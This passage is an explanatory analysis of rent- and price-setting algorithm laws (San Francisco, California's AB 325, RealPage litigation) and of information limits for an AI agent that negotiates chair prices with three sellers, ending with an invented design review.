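| San Francisco's ordinance of 2024 | Selling or using software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or occupancy | No | No, only residential rents |

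San Francisco allows rent-setting software that uses only public data or a landlord's own records, although Mondaq describes both San Francisco and Philadelphia as banning the use of algorithms to set rents.

California's definition of a common pricing algorithm is by far the broadest. It covers any methodology that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or "otherwise influence" a price. The chair agent uses B's quote to influence A's price. The platform could reply that it is the agent's only user, and that A and B just bargain with the agent. This argument is good if the agent buys for the platform itself, but weaker if it also advises A, B and C through their accounts.

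Even if the definition covers the agent, using it is not unlawful by itself. Refusing to buy A's chair for more than $84 is ordinary bargaining, and it would be odd to call it coercion. But if the agent recommends that B charge $95 and the platform hides B's products until B does, that could violate the law even if B has not agreed to anything with A or C.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but those facts don't have to tend to exclude independent action. A customer of the chair platform might therefore obtain its message logs with less evidence than a federal court would require. Federal courts apply their own pleading rules, so the change may matter mainly in state court.

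In November 2025, RealPage sued over New York's law, arguing that software's advice to landlords is speech protected by the First Amendment, especially when it relies on public information. It had made a similar argument against a ban in Berkeley, California. A rule against repeating B's confidential quote would be easier to defend against this argument than a rule against analysing public prices.

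### Harm without an agreement

A law against conspiracies doesn't cover a vendor that raises prices without its customers' knowledge, and a data rule doesn't either if the vendor can raise them using public data. Harrington and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein proposed a remedy for this harm in *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms* (December 2025). Any such remedy must govern how the vendor designs its product, because the customers may have done nothing wrong.

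In earlier work, Harrington criticised other proposed remedies for ignoring the benefits of pricing software and possibly failing to prevent the harm. RealPage's terms are open to both criticisms. Software trained on year-old data with no local detail may be slower to recommend lower rents in a recession, and the vendor may still be able to recommend high rents.

Harrington's adoption test suggests a possible design rule, though he and Weinstein might not choose it. A vendor could use any data that improved its predictions, but its average recommended price would not be allowed to rise as more competitors signed up. An auditor with access to the software could check this directly.

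The rule would suit a tool that recommends prices to chair sellers. It would be less effective for the negotiating agent, which could keep its own offers low while revealing B's discount to A, so the agent also needs limits on information.

### Limits for the chair agent

| Limit | Benefit | Bargaining power lost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each seller | Notes on B's concessions can't turn up in talks with A | The agent can't use B's freight costs to challenge A's | The agent treats A differently when only B's records change |
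| No names attached to offers | A can't be sure which rival cut its price | Little, since the price does most of the work | A's replies refer to B, or A matches B's offers elsewhere |
| Binding quotes only | B can't test a price rise without risking the order | Cautious sellers may quote higher because they can't withdraw | Sellers revise or cancel quotes after learning what others did |
| Delay before releasing prices | Sellers can't respond quickly to a discount | The agent can't play this week's offers against each other | Quotes move soon after each release |
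| Aggregation | One seller's price is harder to work out | An average puts less pressure on A than a real offer | A seller can calculate a rival's quote from the average and its own |
| No statements about rivals' future prices | Sellers can't coordinate a rise in advance | None, because the agent can't buy at next month's price today | Several sellers end discounts on the same day |
| Complete logs | A reviewer can see what each seller learned | None directly, though staff may bargain more cautiously | Offers or orders appear without matching messages |
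| Seller terms that say what is shared | Sellers who trust that quotes are secret have more reason to give discounts | The platform can't quietly start showing offers to rivals | Sellers write messages that make sense only if a rival reads them |

These limits work poorly if the platform uses only one or two of them. Keeping a separate memory for each seller doesn't help if a program that sees every quote sets the agent's offers to A. With only three sellers, removing names from quotes does little to hide whose they are, and an average of the three is almost as revealing. Instructing the agent to keep quotes confidential is easy but unreliable, so the safest way to stop it from revealing B's quote to A is never to give it that quote.

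A suitable delay depends on how patient the sellers are. Among three equal sellers, collusion can survive a delay of up to three weeks if they value next week's profit at 90% of this week's, and up to 40 weeks if they value it at 99%. At 99%, RealPage's 12-month limit would be long enough, but the 45 days in the Agri Stats settlement would not. At 99.5%, even 12 months would be too short. A platform that doesn't need to publish its sellers' prices therefore has little reason to do so, even after a delay.

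The wording of the seller terms also matters. "We may show your quote to other sellers" discloses the practice honestly, but all three sellers learn from it that the others are accepting the same arrangement. "We will not show your quote, or anything calculated from it, to another seller" protects B's discount, provided the software works that way.

Under these limits, the agent can no longer tell A to beat an offer of $85. This drawback may be small, because sealed quotes and open bargaining lead to the same average price under the assumptions discussed earlier. The platform can also recover some bargaining power by setting a price cap before it sees any quotes.

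Suppose again that each seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $100, and that a chair is worth $100 to the customer. The best cap for the customer is $80. It lowers A's quote from $80 to about $77, because A now has to take account of the cap as well as its rivals. The customer's average gain rises from $20 to $21.25 per order, even counting the one week in eight when nobody can supply a chair for $80 or less.

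The cap works only if the platform is prepared to go without a chair. The platform must also not base the cap on recent quotes, or it will reveal them. And the cap could drive sellers away. C's chairs cost $90, so C could never win an order under an $80 cap and might stop quoting. If B also left, A could charge $80 every week.

### A review from start to finish

Suppose the platform asks a reviewer to approve the following configuration. All the results are invented.

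- The platform buys chairs for customers and earns a fixed $5 on each.
- A separate copy of the agent, with its own memory, negotiates with each seller.
- A small program sees every quote and gives each copy a target price, $1 below the lowest rival quote.
- The agents may not mention other sellers or their offers.
- Quotes are binding, but sellers can add free text.
- The developer retrains the model every three months on all three sellers' quotes.
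- The seller terms say that the platform "may use quotes to obtain better prices".

B's price is reaching A through the target, even though the agents have separate memories and can't mention rivals. When the reviewer replays negotiations with A and raises B's quote from $85 to $87, the agent's average counteroffer rises by $1.90. Repeated runs with no change differ by only 30 cents. Retraining may be a second route, since the data come from only three sellers and can be only a few days old.

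The reviewer then considers the effect on prices. It is reassuring that the platform gains nothing from a higher chair price and that quotes are binding. But A learns about B's price before it next quotes, and there are only three sellers, who offer identical chairs and compete for small orders every week. On balance, the reviewer expects the leak to discourage discounts.

The first 20 weeks of records fit that prediction. The average price paid fell from $84 to $82 in the first month, then rose to $88. B's opening quote rose from $86 to $92, although timber, freight and customer demand hardly changed. The records can't prove that the agent caused the increase, because they cover one market without a comparison group, but they are enough to reject the platform's claim that the first month's saving shows the design is safe.

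The reviewer finds no promise among the sellers in the log's 400 messages. In one worrying message, C said it could hold $95 through the spring "if the others did". The agent neither answered the message nor passed it on, so it doesn't establish a rim, but it does suggest that C thinks its messages might reach A and B.

On these facts, the legal risk in the US is fairly low. The platform is bargaining for a lower price, nobody has agreed to exchange information, and the agent doesn't recommend prices to sellers. AB 325 might cover the software, but there is no sign of a conspiracy or coercion. The risk in the EU is higher because the seller terms make it easier to argue that B foresaw the disclosure and accepted it.

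A reviewer should refuse this configuration, mainly because a simpler one could save as much without passing quotes between sellers. The decision might read as follows.

| Part of the design | Decision |
|---|---|
| Target price based on rivals' quotes | Remove it. Each seller submits one sealed, binding quote, and a simple program chooses the lowest. |
| Separate agents and memories | Keep them for questions about delivery and quality. They can't see any other seller's quote. |
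| Free text | Remove it from quotes. Sellers enter only price, quantity and delivery date. |
| Retraining on sellers' quotes | Stop it, and go back to a model trained without them. |
| Result of each order | Tell each seller only whether it won. |
| Price cap | Don't use one until the platform has found another seller that can compete with A and B. |
| Seller terms | Promise not to show any seller's quote, or anything calculated from it, to another seller. |
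| Logs | Keep every message, quote and software change. Only the reviewer can search across sellers. |
| Approval | Allow the revised design for 26 weeks, after a new replay test finds no effect beyond the noise. |

Under the revised design, if A quotes $84 and loses, it still learns that somebody quoted $84 or less. The platform can't hide this from a seller that knows whether it got the order, but A doesn't learn who won or by how much.

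During the 26 weeks, the reviewer should compare each seller's quotes with its costs and check whether sellers have started changing prices on the same day. If B's quote rises by more than $3 over four weeks while costs and demand stay the same, the platform should investigate before the approval runs out. It should also ask for a new review before it changes its $5 fee to a percentage, gives sellers a pricing tool or begins selling its own chairs.
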